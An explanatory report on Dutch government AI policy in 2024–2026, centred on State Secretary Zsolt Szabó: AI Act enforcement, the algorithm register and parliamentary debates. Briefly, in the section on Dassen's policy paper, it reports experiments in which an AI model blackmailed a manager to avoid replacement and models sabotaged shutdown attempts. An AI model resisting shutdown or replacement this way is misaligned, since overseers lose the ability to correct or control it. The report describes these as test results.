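# Zsolt Szabó and Dutch government AI policy, 2024–2025

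## Szabó's career, his office and his stated view of AI

Ferenc Zsolt Szabó (born 24 November 1961 in Amsterdam) is a Dutch politician and former technology executive who served as State Secretary for Kingdom Relations and Digitalisation from 2 July 2024 to 3 June 2025. A state secretary is a junior member of the Dutch cabinet with their own portfolio within a ministry. Szabó served in the Ministry of the Interior, and his portfolio included policy on artificial intelligence. He represented the Party for Freedom (PVV), Geert Wilders's radical-right party, in the four-party cabinet of the independent prime minister Dick Schoof, and he resigned when the PVV left that cabinet. During his eleven months in office, the first rules of the European Union's AI Act took effect, and the Dutch government had to decide who would enforce that law, how openly public bodies would report their algorithms,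 and on what terms civil servants could use generative AI.

### Career

Szabó studied political science at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam and worked at the IT consultancy CMG from 1988 to 2000. From June 2003 to November 2006 he sat in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, for the conservative-liberal VVD, as its spokesman on digitalisation, development cooperation and defence. Some accounts wrongly say he left in 2005, but the Eerste Kamer's *Zsolt Szabó*, an official curriculum vitae on the Dutch senate's website, and the Dutch government's *Zsolt Szabó* both give the 2003 and 2006 dates.

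Szabó was a vice president at the consultancy Capgemini, working on digital services, from March 2007 until he joined the cabinet. A longer curriculum vitae, also held by the Eerste Kamer (2024), lists trend reports on cloud computing, mobility and government services, and a book called *Linkse & Rechtse ICT* ("Left-wing and right-wing ICT"). He remained a VVD member until 2024, when the PVV asked him to take the post.

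Szabó's *Motivatie* (2024), the letter he wrote for his parliamentary hearing, argued that people had once seen digitalisation mainly as progress and now understood that it needed rules on ethics, the human dimension and resilience. At the hearing on 20 June 2024, according to a report carried by Nordot, he told members of parliament that "AI needs to be centralised", with no conflicting policies between regions or between ministries. He also wanted to look early on at how the government used AI in critical areas such as social security, and said that "fundamental rights should never be compromised because of the use of algorithms". The subject was sensitive because the Dutch tax authority had used biased automated systems in deciding on childcare benefits, a scandal that brought down a government in 2021.

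### What the office could decide

Szabó did not have enough power to centralise AI policy. His official list of tasks covered digital policy coordination, European and international digital policy, and setting norms for technology "in society and government", including AI and algorithms. It did not put him in charge of the AI that other ministries ran.

In October 2024 the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit, published a survey of AI in central government, and the Tweede Kamer's committee for digital affairs sent Szabó a list of questions about it. His replies of 8 November appear in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024). Asked how he carried out his coordinating task, he wrote that he set frameworks, supported all layers of government and urged them to act where necessary. Each ministry remained responsible for its own use of AI. A decree on the government's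 chief information officers allowed him to monitor and coordinate, which in practice meant asking ministries for information. They were to report any banned uses of AI by the end of January 2025 and their high-risk systems in February.

The committee's third question was whether Szabó could force ministries and agencies to switch off undesirable AI systems. He did not answer yes or no. He wrote that the AI Act sorts systems into risk categories, that compliance would be supervised, though the government was still working out how, and that he himself could monitor and coordinate. He named no power to order a shutdown, so his answer amounts to a no. It also didn't address systems that were legal but unwise, since the AI Act deals with unlawful ones. Only the minister whose department ran such a system could be expected to stop it.

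He was similarly careful when the committee asked, in question 13, whether his mandate fell short. He replied that the task required more than a mandate, that budget, capacity and formal responsibility for the system had to match it, and that the government was revising the chief information officer system to that end. Final responsibility for AI in central government lay with the ministers of the relevant departments. A state secretary in this position can write good rules and press colleagues who ignore them to comply, but needs their cooperation to achieve a uniform policy.

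The risk categories he referred to are the core of the AI Act. The strictest covers practices that have been banned since 2 February 2025, including police use of real-time facial recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions such as preventing a terrorist attack. Organisations may use high-risk AI systems only under strict requirements. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Reactie op factsheets digitale strategische autonomie* (2025) gives assessment systems in education and systems for selecting job applicants as examples. Some other systems must meet transparency requirements, so that people know, for instance, that they are talking to a chatbot. Most remaining applications face no specific requirements. The act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and a European AI Office supervises these models.

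### The debate of 30 January 2025

Szabó set out his view of AI at some length in a committee debate on emerging technologies, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model R1. Press reports said DeepSeek had built a serious rival to the American models for about six million dollars, and nearly every speaker mentioned the reports. Szabó was cautious and repeated that he was assuming they were right.

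About AI in government he was much less cautious. The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025), the edited verbatim record, has him expecting that AI applications would possibly find their way into almost every process the government carries out. He named three benefits for public services:

- Chatbots and virtual assistants could answer citizens and businesses quickly, outside office hours too, and relieve civil servants of routine work.
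- Analysis of the large amounts of data that the government holds on citizens could help it understand individual needs and offer tailored services.
- Automation could speed up procedures and save money.

He attached no figures, agency or pilot project to any of these. The second benefit, personalised services, is sensitive in the Netherlands after the childcare benefits scandal, because it also relies on analysing citizens' data to sort individual cases. Elsewhere in the debate, Szabó said that he weighed privacy and discrimination when assessing a new technology, and that government should set an example of responsible use. He did not connect those concerns to the plan for personalised services.

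Szabó saw AI as coming mainly from the United States. He called Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk a "must read" for his officials, because he wanted them to understand how Americans think and how they want to bring their developments to Europe. He had also read in it about Pager, a monkey that played the video game Pong through a brain implant made by Musk's company Neuralink. Szabó thought such implants might let people think a million times faster, and his personal opinion was that the technology would go ahead. He also doubted the usual government practice of commissioning reports from research bureaus to learn about new technology, which he called a habit from the 1980s.

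Jesse Six Dijkstra of New Social Contract (NSC), one of the four coalition parties, asked the question about severe risk. He feared that safety would be lost in an innovation race between the United States and China, with Europe too weak to act as a counterweight. President Trump had just withdrawn President Biden's executive order on AI, which Six Dijkstra described as the last bit of American safety policy, leaving American laboratories bound by no safety measures. OpenAI had also announced o3, a model that he said could already beat most software developers. He argued that AI that can improve AI was therefore a realistic next step, and he doubted that anyone could foresee all the consequences unless safety became an international priority. He asked how the state secretary assessed these developments.

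In a four-sentence reply, Szabó said it was important that AI models came with safety guarantees. He said his ministry was working on this with the Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He added that the innovation race and safety policy were part of the international AI strategy then in preparation, and that he would gladly take the points into account. He did not mention the withdrawn order or AI that improves AI, and gave no assessment of his own.

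Buijsse, of the VVD, also got no direct answer when he asked what would indicate that a technology was becoming too influential or too unsafe for the population. Szabó replied by describing the government's purchasing policy for foreign cameras. Neither member pressed him. Six Dijkstra said in the second round that he had no unanswered questions, and Buijsse said he was satisfied. The chair's closing list of commitments included nothing on severe AI risk.

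Judging by this debate, Szabó had very little to say about severe or long-term risks from AI. This is partly excusable, because the agenda consisted mostly of letters on deepfakes and quantum technology, and the Foreign Ministry was writing the strategy. But he speculated freely about brain implants, which were not on the agenda either. He could also give a definite answer when a member kept asking. Six Dijkstra asked several times whether the cabinet would keep real-time facial recognition out of, for example, the policing of demonstrations, and Szabó finally replied, "We simply follow the AI Act." Szabó also committed to considering another of Six Dijkstra's points, running generative AI locally instead of in the cloud, in a forthcoming policy position.

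### The international AI strategy

The strategy to which Szabó referred the safety question had begun with a motion by Six Dijkstra himself. A motion is a short text in which members of parliament set out facts and considerations and then ask the government to do something. Before the vote, the responsible cabinet member usually either leaves the matter to the judgement of the house or advises against the motion. The house may adopt a motion against the government's advice. Adopted motions are not legally binding, but ignoring one has political consequences, and the government normally has to explain what it will do. In December 2025, for instance, the then state secretary sent parliament a plan of action for a batch of motions adopted against the government's advice, according to a Tweede Kamer agenda.

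Six Dijkstra, Ceder and colleagues tabled *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Six Dijkstra c.s* on 14 May 2024, before Szabó took office. They cited the risks of automated cyber-sabotage, mass surveillance, large-scale disinformation and people losing control of advanced autonomous systems. They asked the government to map the ways AI could threaten society and the democratic state, and to write an international AI strategy for the diplomacy needed to counter disruptive autonomous systems worldwide.

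The two Dutch intelligence services and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security answered the first request with a threat analysis on 9 December 2024. The second request, for a strategy, took far longer. In the January debate Szabó said he expected the strategy by the end of June 2025, but the cabinet fell on 3 June.

A letter on AI sent to parliament on 21 August 2025 answered five academic factsheets on digital strategic autonomy, meaning the ability to make one's own choices without outside pressure through technology. It described the international strategy as still in preparation. According to an internal note of the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025), Szabó and the then economy minister, Dirk Beljaarts, had approved the letter, but it stayed in the ministry because the cabinet fell, and their successors had to approve it again. The version sent was mostly about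 Europe's lag in investment and computing power, and it favoured "minimal regulation" that still offers legal protection. It left the security risks of AI to the strategy, as Szabó had done.

In December 2025 the Dutch government told parliament that it was still developing the document. Three members of a different cabinet released it on 3 July 2026, a year later than Szabó had said. Their covering letter, *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts, 2026), presents the document as carrying out the 2024 motion.

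The Dutch government's *De Nederlandse Internationale AI-Strategie* is broader than what the motion asked for and has a different emphasis. Its three goals are, in order, competitiveness, sovereignty, and responsible and safe use, although the English announcement, the Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026), puts safety in the title. The risks it describes are misuse, military change, and systems that make mistakes or behave unpredictably. This is about as close as it comes to the concern in the motion that people will lose control of AI, but some of its measures are relevant to that concern. The Netherlands will explore "compute governance", or international oversight of the powerful computing infrastructure on which advanced AI runs, with like-minded countries. It will also seek to join an international network for measuring and evaluating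 advanced AI, and the cabinet will examine whether a Dutch AI safety institute is desirable and feasible.

### Dassen's charge against parliament

By the summer of 2026, some members of parliament were asking about these risks far more directly. On 4 June, the committee for public expenditure asked what the government would do if AI became smarter than humans, and at what point it would stop further development. Aerdts (2026), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*, began the reply by observing that AI is getting better step by step at more and more tasks.

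Three weeks later Laurens Dassen, leader of the pro-European party Volt, submitted his own policy paper, with a cover letter dated 25 June (*Geleidende brief*, 2026). In the paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, he criticises "an alarming lack of urgency" in parliament and calls the cabinet's policy too fragmented, too noncommittal and too slow. He supports this with a count of motions. By his figures, members tabled the first three on AI in 2022, out of 5,010 that year, and have since averaged about 25 a year. They tabled 916 on asylum over the same period. Of the AI motions he classified, 40 were mainly about opportunities and 29 expressed concern, but only eight of those 29 called for regulation.

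Such a count measures attention more than quality. The 2024 motion on losing control of autonomous systems counts as one item, yet it led to a threat analysis and a national strategy. Dassen's better evidence is the government's response to a 2023 Volt proposal for a ministry-by-ministry analysis of AI's effects. Prime minister Mark Rutte called the idea too bureaucratic, but the house adopted it. Szabó's predecessor, Alexandra van Huffelen, answered with what Dassen considers a generic letter.

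The January 2025 debate fits his complaint fairly well. Of the six members present, only Six Dijkstra raised the possibility of AI that improves AI, and he did not follow up on the four-sentence answer he received. Volt's own speaker asked about public values, quantum technology and European cooperation. Six Dijkstra had called AI models that develop new AI models with little human involvement a realistic next step, while Dassen's paper presents them as already existing. The paper also discusses loss of control at length. It cites a test by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude, in a constructed scenario, blackmailed a manager who planned to replace it, and a study in which eight of thirteen models sabotaged attempts to shut them down. These were experiments, not incidents in ordinary use, a difference that Dassen's retelling tends to obscure. His proposals include a worldwide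 coalition with a non-proliferation treaty, verification mechanisms built into AI chips, criminal liability for breaking AI rules, and a council of experts to advise the government.

The cabinet did not share his alarm. At the end of June, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs replied to questions he had asked in a committee debate. It saw no need for a separate ministerial AI council, though the government was assessing how to secure technical knowledge of AI within its own ranks. According to the ministry's internal memo *Beantwoording vragen Volt over AI* (2026), the position was that the export ban that kept Anthropic's newest models from users outside the United States had little direct effect on competitiveness for now. The cabinet also saw no need for a European summit on AI. Dassen (2026), in *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen*, called that an inaccurate reading of events and asked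 the government to press for one anyway.

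## Who would enforce the AI Act in the Netherlands

When Szabó told members of parliament in January 2025 that the government simply followed the AI Act, no Dutch authority had the power to enforce it. The Act applies directly in every EU country, but each country must appoint its own regulators for most of the rules. These market surveillance authorities can investigate AI systems, have them removed from the market and impose penalties. Szabó shared responsibility for appointing them, in work led jointly by the ministries of Economic Affairs, the Interior and Justice. Economic Affairs published the resulting plan in April 2026, more than ten months after he resigned.

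### The timetable

Szabó gave parliament the Act's timetable on 8 November 2024, in his answer to question 12 of the Tweede Kamer committee:

- On 2 February 2025 the bans on prohibited practices take effect.
- By 2 August 2025 member states must have named their regulators and set penalties. Rules for general-purpose models start on the same day.
- On 2 August 2026 the requirements for high-risk systems and the transparency duties start.
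- On 2 August 2027 requirements start for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU product rules, such as medical devices and machines.

Szabó also gave the wrong deadline for older government systems. He wrote that high-risk systems that public bodies were using before 2 August 2026, and did not significantly change afterwards, had to comply by 31 December 2030. Article 111 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. The December date in the same article applies to AI in the EU's own large databases, such as those for visas and asylum. Members of the Dutch senate quoted Szabó's answer in February 2025 but wrote "August 2030". His reply of 6 May, in the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), did not mention a date.

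Five months make little difference here, and the senators were more concerned about the length of the grace period. They asked whether "the sooner, the better" should apply to systems that could harm people's health, safety or rights. Szabó replied that the period gave organisations time to work towards the requirements step by step. The systems already had to comply with administrative law and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He thought it "very sensible" to consider the Act's requirements when buying or building new systems.

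The EU has since changed part of the timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the AI omnibus, to make compliance simpler for companies. In April 2026 Aerdts, the state secretary for Economic Affairs and Climate, expected the negotiations to push several dates back. By August the start of the high-risk requirements had moved from August 2026 to December 2027, according to *AP waarschuwt* (Monterie, 2026), an article on the Dutch technology site Computable. The transparency duties still began on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission started enforcing the Act, according to *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026). The delay gives the Netherlands more time to appoint regulators for high-risk systems, but it does not affect the bans, which are already in force.

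### The missed deadline

Nine months before the August 2025 deadline, Szabó told parliament that the Netherlands would probably miss it. Regulators can use their powers under the Act only after a national implementing law has come into force. Because AI is used in many sectors and the Act affects many existing laws, a large number of ministries and regulators had to agree on how to divide the work. The law then had to go through the compulsory consultations and checks for new legislation. The cabinet had foreseen the problem and argued, "unfortunately without success", for longer deadlines in the European negotiations, which ended before Szabó took office.

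Certain uses of AI were therefore illegal for a time, but no Dutch regulator could fine anyone for them under the Act. The first six months of this gap resulted from the Act's own timetable, which set the bans for February and the appointment of regulators for August, and the rest resulted from the Dutch delay. Szabó pointed out that breaching the bans would be an unlawful act in civil law, so citizens or companies who suffered damage could go to the civil courts.

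If a company indiscriminately collected pictures of faces from websites to build a facial recognition database, which the Act forbids, a woman whose photographs were in it could have sued from February 2025. She would first have had to find out about the database, then pay for a lawyer and show what damage she had suffered. A market surveillance authority could have investigated and penalised the company without waiting for a victim to come forward.

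Szabó did not mention in that answer that the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, can already act under the GDPR when someone processes personal data unlawfully. A face database contains such data. The consumer authority ACM can also intervene when companies use algorithms to mislead consumers. Aerdts made both points in 2026. The enforcement gap was therefore widest for practices that existing laws cover less easily, such as manipulative AI that uses no personal data and does not target consumers.

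The left-wing party PRO also raised face scraping in parliament. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), a list of written questions about the supervision plan, it said that Meta was doing this on a large scale and asked who had the authority to intervene. The example is doubtful, because the newspaper article PRO cited was about Meta collecting users' photos and posts for its AI, while the ban concerns facial recognition. But the question was fair, since the ban had been in effect for more than a year.

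### The inventory of prohibited practices

The government also had to check its own systems, through reports that Szabó had requested from the ministries. In May 2025 he told the Eerste Kamer that this inventory had found no AI systems classed as prohibited practices, but that he could not be absolutely certain. He also referred to the ministries' promise to register high-risk systems publicly by the end of 2025.

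This is only moderately reassuring, because each organisation was responsible for classifying its own systems, with help from guides, webinars, a working group and a consultation hour. The court of audit's October 2024 survey had also found no systems with unacceptable risks, but it too relied on organisations' own reports. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in that survey, including a third of the high-risk ones. An organisation that has never assessed a system may not notice that the system is banned. When the Tweede Kamer committee asked how the missing assessments could be made quickly, Szabó replied that he had no access to the information the court had collected, and recommended existing assessment tools.

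The inventory also covered only central government. Szabó encouraged municipalities and other public bodies to draw up their own.

### What the regulators advised

The previous government had asked the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), the regulator for digital infrastructure, to work out with the other regulators how to divide the tasks. The AP and RDI delivered interim advice in November 2023 and May 2024. Their final advice, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening*, is dated 7 November 2024, the day before Szabó's answers to parliament. They addressed it to him and his colleagues at Economic Affairs and Justice.

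Assigning supervision of AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices was fairly easy, because five inspectorates already supervised those products and could supervise the AI in them too. It was harder to assign the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes education, recruitment, benefits, policing and migration. One option was to give each use to the existing inspectorate closest to it, so that the education inspectorate would supervise AI in schools and the labour inspectorate would supervise AI in workplaces. The other was to give most of the uses to a single regulator with a broad remit.

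The regulators chose the second model. An education inspectorate knows how schools use software, but a market surveillance authority also has to deal with the companies that develop, import and sell it, many of which have no other connection to education. To do this, every inspectorate would have needed a wider mandate and its own AI specialists. The regulators therefore advised making the AP responsible for most of the high-risk uses, the transparency duties and the bans, with exceptions for the financial sector. The sector inspectorates would keep their existing powers and work closely with the AP.

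The advice gives an example of why regulators would need to work together. In it, nearly all Dutch secondary schools use the same AI system to assess pupils, and the system turns out to break the Act's rules and may discriminate. The market surveillance authority could order the producer to recall and repair it, and restrict its use in the meantime. Schools would suddenly lose a tool they depended on, so the authority would have to plan the intervention with the education inspectorate. For such cases, the AP and RDI wanted a legal basis for sharing information and for a cooperation agreement, which could also cover what to do when regulators disagree.

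They asked ministers to prioritise appointing a regulator for the bans, a step they had already called "particularly urgent" in May 2024. They also warned that the structure would work only with enough staff and money.

### The plan of April 2026

No decision followed while Szabó was in office. In September 2025 the government was still promising to inform parliament once it had made one. On 20 April 2026 Aerdts sent parliament the plan, on behalf of seven members of the cabinet including the state secretary at Szabó's old ministry. It names ten authorities:

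| Authority | What it would supervise |
|---|---|
| AP | Nearly all bans and transparency duties; high-risk AI in biometrics, education, employment, public benefits and essential services, emergency services, policing, migration and democratic processes |
| RDI | Radio equipment; part of critical infrastructure |
| ILT, the transport and environment inspectorate | Pleasure craft and cableways; part of critical infrastructure |
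| NVWA, the food and consumer product authority | Toys and gas appliances; machines and protective equipment for consumers |
| NLA, the labour inspectorate | Lifts, pressure equipment and equipment for explosive environments; machines and protective equipment for professional use |
| IGJ, the health inspectorate | Medical devices |
| AFM, the financial markets authority | With DNB, credit scoring, insurance pricing and transparency at financial institutions; alone, the bans on manipulation and exploitation there |
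| DNB, the central bank | The tasks it shares with the AFM |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI that most courts use in administering justice |
| Chair of the Council of State's administrative law division | AI that this division uses in administering justice |

The AP and RDI would coordinate the system together, and the RDI would be the central contact point for the public and the European Commission.

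Aerdts wrote that the cabinet had adopted most of the advice. The clearest departure concerns the courts. The AP and RDI had proposed that the AP also supervise AI in the administration of justice, but noted that the Act forbids supervision that affects judicial independence and that this needed more thought. The cabinet instead assigned supervision of the courts' AI to the procurator general and the division chair, so the plan has ten authorities rather than the eight in the advice. This avoids having outside regulators supervise the courts' AI, but the chair would supervise the chair's own division.

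The cabinet also went further than the advice on the AP's internal organisation. The AP had said it wanted to keep its AI work separately recognisable. Under the plan, this work would be independent of and equal to the AP's GDPR supervision, and decisions about the AI Act would need the consent of a board member responsible for the Act.

Seventeen months passed between the final advice and the plan, and Szabó was in office for almost seven of them. The cabinet says it chose to design the supervision carefully and accepted that the law would be late. But the plan changes so little of the advice that the extra care is hard to see in the division of tasks.

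### The objections in parliament

Five parties put written questions to Aerdts about the plan, and nearly all worried about fragmentation. The VVD said the letter described how the cabinet had spread the supervision but not why. The Christian Democrats (CDA) asked how a company or citizen would know which regulator to approach. The right-wing JA21 asked who would take the lead when responsibilities overlapped, and how the AP and RDI could force the others to coordinate.

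The April letter answers the VVD's point better than the VVD acknowledged. The Act indicates which regulators should supervise existing product rules and financial institutions, and a country needs reasons to depart from this. Seven of the ten authorities are on the list for that reason. Most of the remaining work goes to the AP to avoid more fragmentation. JA21's question is harder to answer, because the letter gives the AP and RDI coordinating tasks but no power to overrule another regulator. Under the 2024 advice, the regulators would settle disputes by agreement.

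The VVD also asked whether the delay might lead the Commission to start infringement proceedings against the Netherlands. PRO saw a pattern of implementing digital laws late, and the liberal D66 asked how organisations would get clarity about their obligations in the meantime. Aerdts had written in April that the obligations applied regardless, because the Act has direct effect. Companies therefore have to comply without knowing which regulator's interpretation will count.

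The VVD also asked whether the whole of the Netherlands could become a "sandbox". The Act requires each country to set up at least one sandbox, a scheme in which regulators advise developers on how to meet the rules. As the plan describes it, the Dutch sandbox cannot suspend any rules, so making it nationwide would not free companies from the Act.

Money may be the more serious problem. Aerdts had said that regulators might need extra funds or have to shift money from existing work. PRO thought it unrealistic to expect the new supervision not to raise costs, and the CDA feared that the law would give regulators tasks they could not carry out. In September 2026 the government's budget gave the AP €56.8 million for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, according to *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026). That cut of about 5% is a poor start for the regulator due to take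 on the largest share of the work, though separate money for the AI Act could still follow, because the cabinet has said it will submit the bill only when it is fully funded.

### Where the implementing bill stands

The government opened a six-week public consultation on the bill along with the April letter. The law did not require one, but officials at Economic Affairs' Directie Digitale Economie thought it desirable because of public interest in AI. In their memo, they planned for the cabinet to discuss the bill around the summer of 2026 and then send it to the Council of State, which advises on all legislation. The bill then has to pass both houses of parliament.

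In mid-August, when the bans had been in force for eighteen months without a regulator, Monterie was still describing the AP as the "intended" regulator for most high-risk systems. The AP had begun to prepare organisations for the new rules and invited them to join a pilot for the fundamental rights impact assessment. In this assessment, public bodies and companies providing public services examine how a high-risk system could harm people before they start using the system. From December 2027 they will have to report the results to the AP. The Netherlands may well have its regulators in place by then.

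## The public register of government algorithms

Until Dutch regulators can enforce the AI Act, the public depends largely on what government bodies publish about their own systems. They publish this information mainly in the Algoritmeregister, a public website where they describe the algorithms they use. The government launched it in 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal and partly in response to a motion from parliament. Szabó inherited the register, along with a promise that ministries would enter all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

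### The register and the algorithm framework

The register covers more than AI. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) defines an algorithm as a set of instructions that a computer carries out automatically. People may write those instructions, for example in a program that follows the law step by step to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit. An AI system learns its instructions from data.

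Each entry has required fields for the most important information and optional fields for the rest, such as a reference to a human rights assessment or a description of the data an algorithm uses. Organisations often leave the optional fields blank, and Szabó wanted them to fill in more. His officials checked every entry before publishing it.

A government guide sorts algorithms into four categories, which the finance minister and state secretaries list in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025):

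- Category A: AI systems that are high-risk under the AI Act.
- Category B: other algorithms that affect people or organisations.
- Category C: algorithms that an organisation has other reasons to publish.
- Category D: algorithms that are exempt.

Most of the disagreement in parliament was about category B. A simple program that picks out tax returns for extra checks may fall outside the Act's high-risk rules, but it can still lead to an investigation of someone who has done nothing wrong.

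The algorithm framework (Algoritmekader) is an online collection of legal requirements, recommended measures and tools for civil servants who build, buy or use algorithms. It covers, for instance, how to detect bias and organise human review. Szabó feared that without it, public bodies would struggle to find their way through the many guides and white papers. In November 2024 he promised to add the AI Act's requirements to the framework by the end of March 2025.

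### The Court of Audit's survey

For its October 2024 survey, the court of audit asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they were using or had experimented with in the previous five years, and to estimate each system's risk category under the AI Act. All 70 replied. The court did not check whether their answers were correct or complete. It left out military and national security systems, as well as AI that civil servants used on their own initiative.

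The organisations listed 433 systems, of which 22 (5%) were in the register. Of the 433, 120 were in use, 167 were experiments, 141 had already ended, and five had an unknown status. Many of these systems did not need to be in the register. Even if all 22 registered systems were in use, the register covered less than a fifth of the 120 in use.

In February 2025, senators described the 5% as the share of high-risk systems in the register, although the court had counted systems of every risk level. In the Tweede Kamer, several members used a figure of 2%, which Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA attributed to the Open State Foundation. This figure was about algorithms in general. Marieke Koekkoek of Volt said the 600 registered algorithms were 2% of those directly affecting citizens. That would mean 30,000 such algorithms, yet she put the total number of government algorithms at 16,000. Szabó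 said nobody knew how many government algorithms affected people, so any percentage for the whole register is a guess.

The survey's figures on risk assessments are more worrying than the 5%. Organisations had assessed 132 of the 287 systems in use or on trial, had not assessed 81, and did not know whether the other 74 had been assessed. Some said they had not done an assessment because a pilot was still at an early stage or a system used only public information. Those that had done assessments used about two dozen tools, from full privacy assessments to short checklists of their own.

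The organisations rated 155 of the 287 systems as minimal risk and only 30 as high-risk. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), an English summary of the survey, warns that organisations have an incentive to choose a low category, because high-risk systems must meet strict requirements. This incentive also affects the register, because the promise for the end of 2025 covered only high-risk systems. An organisation that rated a system lower did not have to register it by then.

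### Szabó's defence

In his answers of 8 November 2024, Szabó argued that the 5% did not show how much was missing. Experiments that had no effect on citizens or businesses did not have to be registered, and not every system with a mainly indirect effect did either. He added that finding, assessing and registering systems took time and staff, and that all ministries had promised to register at least their high-risk AI by the end of 2025.

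The example of the benefits agency UWV supports his first point. UWV had reported ten AI systems to the court, but three turned out to be AI components of common office software such as Jira and Trello, which UWV had since switched off. The four systems it used to serve clients were all in the register.

Szabó gave a weaker answer when the committee asked whether the pace was fast enough to register all "impactful" AI systems by the end of 2025, a goal the court described as existing government policy. He replied only that ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems. Elsewhere in the same answers, recorded by the Tweede Kamer, he said he was working to get other systems that affect people registered too, but he gave no date.

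The ministries made their promise before Szabó took office. The finance letter traces it to a government letter of 7 July 2023, when Van Huffelen was state secretary. In the summer of 2025, three other ministries wrote that they had made the agreement with the "previous" state secretary. That could mean Szabó, who had just resigned, but their footnotes refer to the 2023 letter.

Szabó said that public bodies had to weigh the risks before using AI. But when the committee asked whether organisations should immediately stop using systems with unknown risks, he said they should assess the systems first and then decide whether to stop using them, wholly or in part. This meant that unassessed systems could stay in use in the meantime.

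### The debate of 28 January 2025

Szabó and Struycken, the state secretary for legal protection, discussed the register with two parliamentary committees on 28 January 2025. The Tweede Kamer's record shows members of coalition and opposition parties losing patience.

Six Dijkstra began with Preselect Recidive, an algorithm that the police and prosecutors use to estimate how likely a young suspect is to reoffend. It can influence whether a teenager is prosecuted or sent to Halt, an alternative to prosecution for minors. He said that it was very prone to error and that the young people were not even told it existed. Struycken replied that prosecutors could use it only as advice, alongside other information, and that work to improve it had begun in late 2024.

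Valize, from Szabó's own party, had counted 721 entries in the register the day before, up from 340 in April 2024. He asked how on earth it could be so complicated to describe a simple algorithm. Szabó answered that organisations first had to find out which algorithms they used, then describe them correctly and in plain language. He said the register was growing, but not yet fast enough, and that if it went from 2% to 4% in twelve years, "we have really done something wrong."

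Kathmann asked for a clear yes or no on whether the Netherlands would comply with the AI Act the following week, when the bans took effect. Szabó said yes, as far as was known. She was astonished, since the court had just shown how little the government knew about its own systems, and she asked whether the check had included unlisted systems. Szabó needed time to think, and in the second round he said that organisations had looked specifically for prohibited practices. He did not say whether they had checked unlisted systems.

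The members also wanted an overview of algorithms that select people for checks. The cabinet had dropped an earlier plan to list those that might be illegal after the AP advised that the law allows such selection if there are safeguards, including meaningful human involvement. Szabó said that a network of public service agencies would instead examine how its members applied the safeguards. Six Dijkstra asked whether this would not eventually produce the same list, and Szabó agreed that it would. But by his own account each agency would describe only two of its selection tools, so the exercise could not have produced that list.

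Six Dijkstra did not doubt Szabó's intentions, but complained that the policy still relied on urging organisations to act and asked how it could become less noncommittal. He also said he might request a short follow-up debate. Szabó suggested in response that the committee and his ministry align the themes of their future debates. The house later asked every ministry, in motion 1286, to send it a plan for registering category B algorithms, in addition to the existing plans for category A.

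### The ministries' plans

The Ministry of Finance sent its plan on 11 June 2025, eight days after Szabó resigned. Its organisations had 98 algorithms in the register: 48 from customs, 35 from the tax authority, ten from the ministry's policy department and five from Dienst Toeslagen, the agency that pays childcare benefits. None of the four reported any high-risk AI, so the promise for the end of 2025 did not require them to register anything. Customs had finished its list. Dienst Toeslagen was furthest behind. It had 26 category B algorithms, counted in clusters, and planned to publish 11 in 2025 and the rest in 2026. It blamed the delay on new algorithms and a staff shortage.

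The Interior Ministry runs the register but had fewer algorithms in it. *Planning en voortgang Algoritmeregister impactvolle algoritmen juli 2025* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) reports 21 algorithms, 14 of them from the national identity data agency and only one from the core ministry. The ministry aimed to finish its inventory and publish all its high-risk AI and "at least one" category B algorithm by the end of 2025, and to register all its category B algorithms by the end of 2026.

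The housing minister set out the same plan in almost the same words in *Brief van de Minister van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening* (2025). The housing ministry had one algorithm in the register. Both ministers warned that a shortage of IT staff could delay the work.

The climate ministry had no algorithms in the register, according to the Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Brief van de Minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2025). It may have had none to register, since neither the core ministry nor its two agencies reported any in categories A or B. The ministry planned another inventory in November 2025, followed by human rights assessments to categorise what it found. The core ministry's overview would be ready only at the end of June 2026, three months after the ministry's target for bringing the register up to date.

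The motion therefore led ministries to give numbers and dates, which Szabó's encouragement had not done for category B, but it gave no one the power to enforce the dates.

### Should registration be compulsory?

Koekkoek argued in January that registration should be a legal duty. Parliament had adopted a motion asking for this more than three years earlier, and successive cabinets had said they would wait for the AI Act. She described the result as four years of muddling along. Vermeer, of the farmers' party BBB, wanted to go further and asked from what date the government would no longer be allowed to use an unregistered algorithm.

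The finance ministry's figures later strengthened Koekkoek's argument. Under the AI Act, public bodies will have to register high-risk systems once the postponed rules for those systems apply. But the tax authority, customs and Dienst Toeslagen say they have none. On that account, if the government waited for the Act, they would still not have to publish any of the algorithms they use to deal with the public.

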